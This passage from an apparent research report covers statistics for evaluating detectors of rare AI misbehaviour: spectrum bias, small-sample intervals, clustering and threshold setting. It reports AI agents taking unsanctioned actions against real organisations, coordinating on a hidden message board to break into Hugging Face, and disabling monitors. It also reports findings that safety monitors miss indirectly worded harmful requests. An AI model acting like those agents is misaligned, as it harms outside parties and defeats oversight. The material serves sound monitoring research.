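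Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish single-gate from two-gate studies. In a single-gate study, everyone meets the same entry criteria, typically the symptoms that would lead a doctor to order the test. A two-gate study has one set of criteria for people with the disease and another for people without it. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that separate recruitment tends to pick clear-cut subjects because the researchers do not start with people whose disease status is unknown. Biesheuvel and colleagues avoided this problem because their controls, like their cases, were patients with a suspected blood clot.

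Rutjes and colleagues say that spectrum effects in two-gate studies may be an advantage in the early investigation of a new test, but that a case-control study of overall clinical performance should closely mimic a study of ordinary patients.

Two large comparisons of published studies have measured the bias. Both measured a test's accuracy by the odds ratio between its result and the disease. They then calculated a relative odds ratio by dividing the odds ratio in studies with a given design flaw by the odds ratio in studies without it. A relative odds ratio above 1 means the flaw is associated with higher apparent accuracy. For a test with a recall of 50%, a relative odds ratio of 3 would raise the reported recall to 75% if the false positive rate stayed the same.

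Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of diagnostic tests and found a relative odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for those that compared a group of patients with a separate control group. In the 50% example, that interval corresponds to a range of 67% to 82%.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, extended that work with 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses. They split case-control studies into two groups:

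- **Severe cases with healthy controls** had a relative odds ratio of 4.9, with an interval from 0.6 to 37.3. In the 50% example, that is a reported recall of 83%, with an interval from 38% to 97%.
- **Other case-control designs** had a relative odds ratio of 1.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.4.

The 4.9 is the figure closest to extreme sampling, but it comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses and is so imprecise that its interval includes no bias. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The worked example above would have a relative odds ratio between 6 and 7, which is compatible with this evidence but above Lijmer and colleagues' interval.

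Lijmer and colleagues' estimate has a narrower interval partly because of their statistical model. Rutjes and colleagues explain that the earlier analysis used fixed effects, which treat a design flaw as having the same effect for every test. Their own model let the effect vary between tests, which gave wider intervals even though they included more studies. The two results for case-control designs hint that choosing extremes inflates measured accuracy more than recruiting the groups separately does, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

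Two milder flaws had clearer effects. The relative odds ratio was 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively and 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) for studies that collected data retrospectively. A developer's set of confirmed positives usually has both flaws, because someone noticed the cases one at a time and went back through the logs.

The choice of cases can also make a detector look worse than it is. Studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had a relative odds ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues speculate that patients who almost certainly had the disease skipped the test and that patients who almost certainly did not were never sent for it, which left the difficult cases. The same could happen in AI development if an earlier filter had already blocked the blatant positives. A detector tested only on what got past the filter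 would look worse than it would on all traffic, though the estimate would be right for a detector used behind that filter.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the practical effect with a hypothetical doctor who wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with sore throats and similar symptoms, about 10% of whom have one. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds 97% recall and 97% specificity. Another, in the general population, finds 72% recall and 92% specificity. For the doctor's patients, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's.

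### Safety monitors on blunt and indirect requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a spectrum effect in detectors that screen users' requests to a language model. Karne tested 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt), aiming to vary how openly each request stated its purpose without changing the purpose. Two human annotators checked 100 of these three-version sets and agreed that the purpose was unchanged in 97% and 100% of them.

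The study's main comparison covered seven monitors. Four were guard models that read the text. Two were probes, a linear probe and an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

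Six of the seven detectors flagged far more of the blunt requests than of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones, and the attention probe flagged 99% and 45%. The gap was modest only for gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 76% and 59%. A benchmark of blunt requests would therefore have greatly overstated most of the detectors' recall on indirect ones.

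The language model behind the monitors, Gemma-4-31B-IT, refused nearly all the blunt requests. It answered 12 of them at least once in eight attempts, compared with 340 of the indirect ones. Since a monitor adds little by flagging a request the model would refuse anyway, Karne calculated recall separately for requests the model answered and those it refused.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio (95% interval) |
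| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 (4.0–12.9) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 (1.7–2.6) |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 (1.2–1.6) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 (1.0–1.3) |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 (2.6–4.0) |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 (2.7–3.9) |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 (2.3–3.5) |

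The AUC hid most of this gap. The attention probe had an AUC of 0.92 but missed 78% of the requests the model would answer. AUC is usually a weak guide to performance at low false positive rates, and Karne also calculated it over all 647 requests, so the refused ones, which were easier for the monitors to detect, raised it. The gap was smaller at looser thresholds, but at a false positive rate of 10%, the attention probe's ratio was still 1.3 and Llama Guard 3's was 3.1.

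The answered and refused requests in the table are different, so the ratio could partly reflect how serious they were. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guard models, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, from 1.13 to 1.88. The type of harm therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but requests within a category can also differ in severity. The comparison between blunt and indirect versions avoids this problem because it uses the same 647 requests throughout. On a second language model, Qwen3-32B, the four guard models' ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4 on indirect requests.

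For blunt requests, the answered group has only 12 members, as many as the invented developer has positives. Latent Guard caught 2 of the 12, and its ratio is 5.3, with an interval from 2.2 to 14.0. The interval for gpt-oss-safeguard is 1.0 to 5.0, so it might be equally good on both groups or five times worse on the answered group, which is the one that matters.

Karne's choice of negatives also introduced error. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the second collection, the attention probe's ratio rose from 3.2 to 11.3. Karne had also removed conversations marked as toxic from both collections. This is a sensible way to keep harmful requests out of the negatives, but it probably also removed some harmless prompts that are hard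 for a monitor to classify.

An experiment inside Qwen3Guard suggests why blunt requests are easier to flag. Karne calculated the average change in the guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of a request, then added that change while the guard processed other indirect requests. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. Adding a change calculated from harmless requests, reworded in the same way, raised the share to 96%. The guard therefore seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne tried this on only one guard and does not regard it as proof.

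These experiments tested monitors that screen requests from people, not detectors of agents that misbehave on their own initiative, so applying the result to the invented probe is an inference. The same pattern is plausible for the probe, because an agent that explains why it is stopping the monitor gives a detector much more evidence than one that runs a clean-up script without comment.

### Reporting recall by severity

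The most direct remedy is to report recall separately for each grade of severity. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers describe how severe their cases are and compare accuracy between subgroups with a chi-squared test or a logistic model. This is difficult for rare AI behaviours because the subgroups are tiny.

Suppose the invented developer sorts its 12 positives into blatant, intermediate and subtle, with four in each grade. (Four grades would leave three in each.) The probe flags all the blatant and intermediate transcripts and two of the four subtle ones. This looks like a spectrum effect, but the evidence is weak. If the probe were equally good at every grade, the chance that both misses would fall among the four subtle transcripts is

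$$\frac{4}{12} \times \frac{3}{11} = 9\%$$

Flagging all four blatant positives also doesn't establish that the probe is reliable on such cases. A probe with 70% recall on them would flag all four 24% of the time.

Severity may also vary with the incident. If three of the four subtle transcripts come from the incident with both misses, the developer cannot tell whether the probe has trouble with subtle behaviour or with something peculiar to that incident. The people grading severity should not know which transcripts the probe flagged, since they might be tempted to call its misses subtle. Ransohoff and Feinstein similarly warned that a diagnostic test can look more effective than it is unless doctors establish the true diagnosis independently of the test's result.

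### Reweighting to the expected mix

A developer that knows the recall $r_k$ in each grade, and the share $\pi_k$ of real positives that belong to it, can calculate overall recall as

$$\text{recall} = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$$

If each kind of positive case is equally common, the hypothetical probe's recall is 83%. If 80% of real positives are subtle, its recall is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%.

The new figure is more relevant, but it depends mostly on the four subtle transcripts. If the probe had flagged one more of them, the estimate would be 80%, and with one fewer it would be 40%. A standard way to measure how much information reweighting loses is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of transcript $i$ and the weights sum to 1. Each subtle transcript has a weight of 0.2 and each of the others 0.025, so the effective sample size is about six. Reweighting has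 therefore removed about half of the information in an already small sample, before allowing for clustering.

The developer also needs a way to estimate the 80%. It cannot use the mix among its own positives, because people notice blatant behaviour more easily. Without a good estimate, it can still bound overall recall, which is a weighted average of the recall for each grade and so must lie between the lowest and the highest. In the worked example with normal scores, overall recall is between 20% and 75% whatever the mix. Reporting the lowest grade's recall is the cautious choice, although the invented developer's figure for that grade would again come from four transcripts. The range also covers only the kinds of positive that the developer has found. If some agents disable the monitor in a way that nobody has noticed, those transcripts belong to no grade, so changing the weights cannot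 account for them.

### Adding hard negatives

Hard negatives are negatives that closely resemble positives, such as the legitimate monitoring sessions. A developer can collect many more of these than positives, so this part of the problem is easier to fix, but the developer must keep them separate from ordinary traffic or weight them. In the worked example, borderline transcripts made up 5% of negatives. If the developer filled half of its test set with them and counted every transcript equally, it would measure a false positive rate of about 11% instead of the true 2%.

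Using hard negatives to train the detector is riskier. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples and measured its recall on indirect requests that the language model had answered and the guard had not seen in training. Training on harmful requests at all three levels of explicitness raised recall from 24% to 98%, but the guard also began to flag 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels reduced that false positive rate to 1.1% but lowered recall to 89%.

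Karne then added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Recall on the held-out requests stayed high, at 91%, but average recall on 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, which was no better than before any fine-tuning. The same hard negatives did more damage to a guard trained on the harmful requests only in their original wording, cutting its recall on the held-out requests from 42% to under 4%. Karne attributes this to the safe prompts often being indirect, which led the guard to treat indirectness as a sign of safety.

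The training mixture that worked best across these tests had both harmful and harmless examples at every level of explicitness. The invented developer could find plenty of subtle negatives to train on but has only four subtle positives. It would have to create more subtle positives to balance the negatives, and artificial ones can be easier to detect than real ones.

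## What five, ten or fifty positives can show

Twelve positives leave recall very uncertain even if they are perfectly representative. The uncertainty depends on the number of positives, not on how much traffic the developer searched to find them. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts to study rare outputs such as profanity, but used only combinations of prompt and behaviour that had occurred at least 500 times. With $k$ occurrences, the standard error of an estimated frequency is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of that frequency, which is 4.5% for 500 occurrences and 29% for 12.

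### Confidence intervals for recall

A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method treats the observed recall $\hat r = k/n$, where the detector flags $k$ of $n$ positives, as normally distributed:

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}$$

For the invented probe, which flagged 10 of 12, this gives 62% to 104%. If the probe had flagged all 12, the square root would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that 12 transcripts are enough to show the probe never misses.

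The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples are roughly normal. Twelve positives is a small sample, and when recall is near 100% the number flagged has a lopsided distribution. The formula also uses the same few transcripts to estimate the margin of error, so a sample in which the probe happens to catch unusually many positives gives an interval that is too narrow. If the probe's true recall is 90%, it would flag all 12 positives in 28% of samples, and each of those samples would give an interval containing only 100%. Overall, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true recall 71% of the time.

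Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same problem in simulated evaluations of language models with between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which measures how much the result varies when the data are resampled many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Statisticians have long known about this weakness. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the coverage of the normal interval "chaotic" and warned that textbook rules for when it is safe to use cannot be trusted.

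The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit $L$ is the recall at which the detector would flag $k$ or more positives only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $U$ is the recall at which it would flag $k$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^i(1-L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

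For 10 of 12, the exact interval is 52% to 98%.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate value of the true recall instead of at the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the developer believed about recall before the test. A uniform prior treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the detector flags $k$ of $n$ positives, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one caught positive and one missed positive to the data.

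| Method | 10 of 12 flagged | 12 of 12 flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 62% to 104% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact | 52% to 98% | 74% to 100% |
| Wilson | 55% to 95% | 76% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 55% to 95% | 75% to 99.8% |

The last three methods roughly agree, and the choice between them depends on what the developer wants to claim. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that an exact interval has at least its stated coverage whatever the true value is, while an approximate one can fall short. For example, if the true recall were 55%, the probe would flag 10 or more of 12 positives 4.2% of the time, and in all those samples the Wilson interval would lie entirely above 55%. Its lower limit should be too high only 2.5% of the time. The exact interval is therefore the better choice for a minimum recall that other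 people will rely on.

The exact interval is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For small samples, Brown and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 100%. These are good choices for describing what a detector's recall probably is. However, Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation favoured their Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian method's coverage was still generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

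None of these methods gives a precise estimate from a handful of positives. If a detector flags 80% of the positives it is tested on, the exact interval is 28% to 99% with 5 positives, 44% to 97% with 10, and 66% to 90% with 50.

### When the detector catches everything

A developer that wants to show a detector is good enough cares mostly about the lower limit, so it can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. This gives a one-sided 95% lower bound, which is 56% for a detector that catches 10 of 12 positives.

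A detector with recall $r$ flags all $n$ positives with probability $r^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the bound for a detector that flags them all, $r = 0.05^{1/n}$. The table also gives the bound when the detector misses one.

| Positives | Lower bound, all flagged | Lower bound, one missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 12 | 78% | 66% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
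| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

A detector that catches all of five positives could still miss nearly half of the cases it should catch. A single miss also raises the number of positives needed by more than half. Showing a recall of at least 95% takes 59 positives if the detector catches them all and 93 if it misses one. Showing at least 99% takes 299 with no misses and 473 with one.

The rule of three gives nearly the same bounds without a calculator. Let $q = 1 - r$ be the miss rate. The condition $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ is the same as

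$$-n\ln(1-q) = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$$

and for small $q$, $-\ln(1-q)$ is approximately $q$. So if a detector has missed none of $n$ positives, its miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With 12 positives the rule gives 25%, and the exact bound is 22%. The approximation is rough for very small samples (60% instead of 45% for five positives), but it always errs on the cautious side because $-\ln(1-q)$ is never smaller than $q$.

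A developer can also work backwards from the rule to plan a test, but should expect some good detectors to fail. Suppose the developer requires a detector to catch 59 out of 59 positives. A detector with a true recall of exactly 95% would pass only 5% of the time, by design, and one with 99% recall would pass only 55% of the time. To have a good chance of demonstrating 95% recall, the developer needs either a detector much better than 95% or enough positives to allow for a few misses.

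### Positives from the same incident

The calculations above assume that the positives are independent, but a detector tends to catch or miss positives from the same incident together.

Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 0 if transcripts from one incident are no more alike than transcripts from different incidents. It is 1 if the detector always catches either all of an incident's transcripts or none. With $n$ positives in clusters of $m$, the variance of the estimated recall grows by a factor called the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

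$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The invented developer's 12 positives come in clusters of three, so they carry as much information as 12 independent positives if the correlation within clusters, $\rho$, is 0, but only 4 if it is 1.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on two language-model benchmarks. In one of them, GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, each template produces many variants of one question. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points on 10 variants from each of 10 templates. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates were no wider for the 10-template sets, and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

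The value of $\rho$ was 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic but only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. Even in SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random. With those values of $\rho$, the invented developer's 12 positives would be as informative as between 5 and 11 independent ones. Transcripts from one incident are probably more like GSM-Symbolic's variants of a template than SWE-bench's tasks from a repository, because the agents often have the same task and use the same trick, but nobody has measured this for detectors.

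The developer can estimate $\rho$ from its own results by comparing the variation between incidents with the variation within them. The probe flagged every transcript in three incidents and one of three in the fourth, and a standard analysis of variance gives $\rho = 0.5$. The effective sample size is then 6, and treating the result as 5 out of 6 gives an exact interval of 36% to 99.6%, compared with 52% to 98% when the developer ignores the clusters. But four incidents are far too few to estimate $\rho$. If the two misses had come from different incidents, the same calculation would have given $-0.125$, which would suggest no clustering.

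Qiu solves this by taking $\rho$ from earlier results on similar material. For simple accuracy scores, widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The developer could likewise estimate $\rho$ from a more common misbehaviour with dozens of recorded incidents, assuming that the probe's errors cluster the same way in both.

The common alternative, bootstrapping whole clusters, works badly when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. For the invented probe, a resample of the four incidents leaves out the incident with the misses 32% of the time. The bootstrap interval is 50% to 100%, hardly wider than the exact interval that ignores clustering.

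Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage in small samples. The model gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. With their priors, the invented probe's interval is about 42% to 96%. Because there are only four incidents, this result depends strongly on the prior for how much incidents differ.

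Some of the apparent clustering may come from characteristics the developer can measure. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of each programming task, the typical $\rho$ for SWE-bench fell from 0.034 to 0.012. Similarly, a detector's results might cluster by incident mainly because some incidents are more blatant than others. The developer could then remove part of the clustering by estimating recall within each grade of severity, but only if it had several incidents in each grade.

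Collecting more transcripts from the same incidents soon stops helping. As the number per incident grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of incidents divided by $\rho$. With four incidents and $\rho = 0.5$, that limit is 8, so even a thousand transcripts from each incident would give no more information than eight independent positives. A fifth incident would raise the limit to 10.

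### What to count as one case

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much the choice of unit matters. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

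Suppose a detector caught everything in this set. The lower bound on its recall would depend on what the developer counted.

| Unit | Number | One-sided 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | 19 | 85% |
| Runs | 10 | 74% |
| Models | 2 | 22% |
| Evaluations | 1 | 5% |

For a detector that reads whole transcripts, each positive is a transcript, so the 19 actions amount to at most 10 positives. Even 10 overstates the number of independent cases. AISI reports that the cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. That agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. All the runs were also part of one evaluation, and in several of them a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

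The second incident was much larger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. If those 700 were independent cases, a detector that flagged all of them would have a lower bound of 99.6% on its sensitivity.

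The transcripts were far from independent. The agents shared ideas and code on the board, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly sampled 30 agents' records and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments that traced back to that coordinator. Even with $\rho = 0.01$, well below the SWE-bench value, 700 transcripts from one incident would count as about 88 independent ones. With the GSM-Symbolic value of 0.74, they would count as between one and two. A developer with a single incident cannot estimate $\rho$, because doing so requires comparing incidents.

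The right unit to count depends on the claim. If the developer wants to know how well the detector will work on future incidents, it should count incidents. Transcripts are a reasonable unit for a claim about other agents in the same incident, such as an estimate, from a random sample, of the share of the 700 attackers that the detector would find.

The developer also has to decide what counts as catching an incident. The invented probe flagged every transcript in three of its four incidents. If catching an incident means flagging every transcript, the result is 3 out of 4, with an exact interval of 19% to 99%. But the probe flagged at least one transcript in every incident. If one alarm is enough for the developer to stop the agents and investigate, the result is 4 out of 4, with a lower bound of 47%. A detector that flagged just 1% of the participants in a 700-participant attack would raise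 seven alarms. An agent that quietly sabotages one piece of code may leave only one transcript to flag, in which case incident recall and transcript recall are the same.

Since the possible units give such different results, the developer should choose one before running the detector. The developer should also publish both the number of incidents and the number of transcripts, so that readers can recalculate the interval.

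### The AUC with few positives

The AUC uses every positive's score instead of just whether it passed a threshold, so it can be estimated somewhat more precisely than recall. The usual estimate compares every positive with every negative and takes the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher. These pairs are not independent, because each positive appears in many of them. If the true AUC is $A$ and there are $n_P$ positives and $n_N$ negatives, the variance of the estimate is

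$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_P-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_N-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_P\,n_N}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. The Hanley-McNeil method fills these in with approximations that are exact if scores follow exponential distributions:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

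As the number of negatives grows, the variance falls towards $(Q_2-A^2)/n_P$, which depends only on the AUC and the number of positives. For an AUC of 0.9 and 12 positives, the standard error is 0.067 with 12 negatives and 0.060 with unlimited negatives. With unlimited negatives, the standard error is 0.092 for 5 positives and 0.029 for 50. The approximate 95% interval for 12 positives and unlimited negatives is therefore 0.78 to 1.02. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the normal approximation fails here too.

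The formula fails if every positive outscores every negative, because the estimated AUC is then 1 and the estimated standard error is 0. A cautious lower bound on the AUC is recall multiplied by one minus the false positive rate, because the ROC curve never falls after it reaches that recall. If a probe flags 12 of 12 positives at a threshold that 0.1% of negatives exceed, the lower bound on recall is 78%, so the lower bound on the AUC is about 0.78.

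Clustering affects the AUC in the same way it affects recall. The AUC's smaller standard error helps little if a developer has to choose a threshold, because the developer still needs to know recall at that threshold.

### Comparing two detectors on the same positives

Developers often want to know whether a new detector is better than the current one. Running both on the same positives helps because a hard transcript is hard for both, but the positives on which they agree then say nothing about which is better. The evidence is in the disagreements. If the two detectors are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, with an even chance of favouring either one. If all $d$ disagreements favour the same detector, the two-sided p-value is

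$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

In the exact form of McNemar's test, the two-sided p-value is 0.063 for five disagreements all in the same direction and 0.031 for six, so a developer needs at least six to get below the conventional 0.05. If one disagreement goes the other way, the developer needs eight in the first direction.

Suppose the invented developer builds a second detector that flags all 12 positives. The two detectors disagree only on the two positives that the probe missed, which gives a p-value of 0.5. No detector could do better on these positives, so the developer cannot use them to show at the 5% level that any detector beats its current probe. With 12 positives, the test can distinguish a perfect detector only from one that misses at least six.

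Finding realistic differences between detectors takes many more positives. If the better detector has 90% recall, the weaker one has 70%, and the weaker one catches nothing that the better one misses, they disagree on 20% of positives. The developer would then need about 40 positives to have an 80% chance of seeing six disagreements. It would need more if the weaker detector caught some positives that the better one missed, as usually happens.

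A p-value of 0.5 does not mean the detectors are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one system is better than another. With a uniform prior on each detector's recall, and ignoring the pairing, the second detector has an 89% probability of having higher recall than the probe. If the detectors cost the same to run, that is a good reason to prefer the second, but it would not justify claiming publicly that it performs better.

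Even 89% is too high, because both disagreements come from the same incident and count as only one if the developer compares the detectors by incident. With four incidents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, however many transcripts each incident contains. Significance at the 5% level requires positives from at least six incidents. These figures also assume that the developer chose the two detectors without looking at their results on these positives, because the best of many candidates looks better than it is on the cases used to pick it.

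### Setting the threshold with negatives

All the recall figures above are for a fixed threshold, and the developer should use negatives to fix it. The calculation is the same as for a detector that flags every positive. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent negatives, so that the detector flags none of them. The true false positive rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if all $m$ negatives happened to miss the top-scoring share $\alpha$ of the population, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this below 5%, the developer needs

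$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applies this method to detectors of defects in photographs of manufactured products. The method needs at least 59 negatives for a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution and works for any detector that produces a score.

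These are minimum numbers. A developer with more negatives needs less of a safety margin, so it can set a lower threshold and catch more positives. To support a false positive rate of 0.1%, it can let four of 10,000 negatives (0.04%) score above the threshold, or 83 of 100,000 (0.083%).

Too few negatives also make recall unstable. Deng set thresholds from 150 normal images, with a target false positive rate of 10%, and repeated this on three splits of the data. For one detector and one type of image, recall on the same 33 defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the AUC varied by only about 0.006. The splits also changed the normal images that the detector used as its reference, so the threshold may not explain the whole range. Still, someone who saw only one split would not have known that recall could vary so much.

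Deng warns that the negatives must be independent and come from the population the detector will face. Images from one production batch may have to count as a single unit. For AI transcripts, a batch might be one user, one customer's automated pipeline, or one task that thousands of agents attempt. Three thousand transcripts from 50 such sources could count as far fewer than the 2,995 independent negatives required. A change in traffic can also invalidate the threshold, as Karne found with a second collection of harmless prompts.

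The invented developer has a million transcripts, so it can easily draw a large and varied sample. Some of the sampled transcripts may be positives, since about 24 in a million are. A random sample of 2,995 has a 7% chance of containing at least one. If that positive has the highest score, it sets the threshold, and the probe will miss other positives that score slightly lower. In a sample of 100,000, where the threshold is the 84th-highest score, two or three hidden positives would barely change the threshold.

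The developer should set the threshold before it sees the positives' scores. If it lowers the threshold until the probe flags all 12, the bound of 78% no longer applies. If it sets the threshold first, it can say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 0.1% and, separately, with 95% confidence that recall is at least 56%, treating the positives as independent. Each statement has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both are true.

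## Training and testing on the same few positives

The calculations for the invented probe assumed that the developer had used none of the 12 positives to build it. Once a developer uses a positive to train the probe, choose which of the model's layers it reads, or set its threshold, that positive is no longer independent evidence. The probe may well flag it, having been fitted to it, and still miss most new positives. A developer with so few positives will be tempted to use them for both building and testing, because real positives may be the best training material it has.

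### Picking the best of 20 detectors

Choosing between finished detectors uses up positives even if the developer trains nothing on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 useless detectors, each of which flags half of all transcripts at random. Any one of them flags at least 9 of 12 positives 7.3% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.073)^{20} = 78\%$$

On average, the best of the 20 flags 9.2 positives, an apparent recall of 76%.

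The developer would notice that this detector also flags half of the negatives. At a threshold that only 0.1% of negatives exceed, the best of 20 useless detectors would usually flag no positives, so a strict threshold protects well against completely useless detectors. The AUC gives less protection because, even with unlimited negatives, a useless detector's measured AUC on 12 positives has a standard deviation of 0.083, and the best of 20 averages about 0.66.

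A strict threshold also doesn't stop a mediocre detector from looking good. If all 20 detectors have a true recall of 60%, the best flags 10.2 of the 12 on average, or 85%. There is a 33% chance that at least one flags 11 or more, and the developer would then claim with "95% confidence" that recall is at least 66%. (These figures treat the detectors as independent. Twenty probes on neighbouring layers would make many of the same mistakes, so the optimism would be smaller.)

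The measured recall of the best-scoring detector tends to be too high, because the average of the highest of several estimates is never below the highest of their averages. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* contains a short proof and a warning that the overestimate can be large with many candidates and fewer than a few hundred samples. A developer that used the positives only to choose between detectors, not to train them, can still get a valid bound by dividing the 5% risk of error by the number of candidates. If the best of 20 flags all 12 positives, the lower bound on its recall is then $(0.05/20)^{1/12} = 61\%$, rather than the uncorrected 78%.

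Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this optimism on real gene-activity data. They shuffled the labels on 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them from tumours, so that there was nothing left to learn, and then tried 124 versions of ten standard classifiers. The best version typically had an error rate of 31%, lower than the 35% from calling every sample a tumour. With 102 prostate samples, split almost evenly between cancer and normal tissue, the best error rate was 41%. Choosing between types of classifier caused most of the optimism, and tuning each type added only a little.

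They also cut the datasets, with their true labels, to as little as 60% of their size. Each classifier should get worse with less data, but the best error rate stayed about the same because the estimates became noisier and chance lowered the best one more. A developer with very few positives therefore can't tell from its best result whether the shortage of data has made its classifiers worse.

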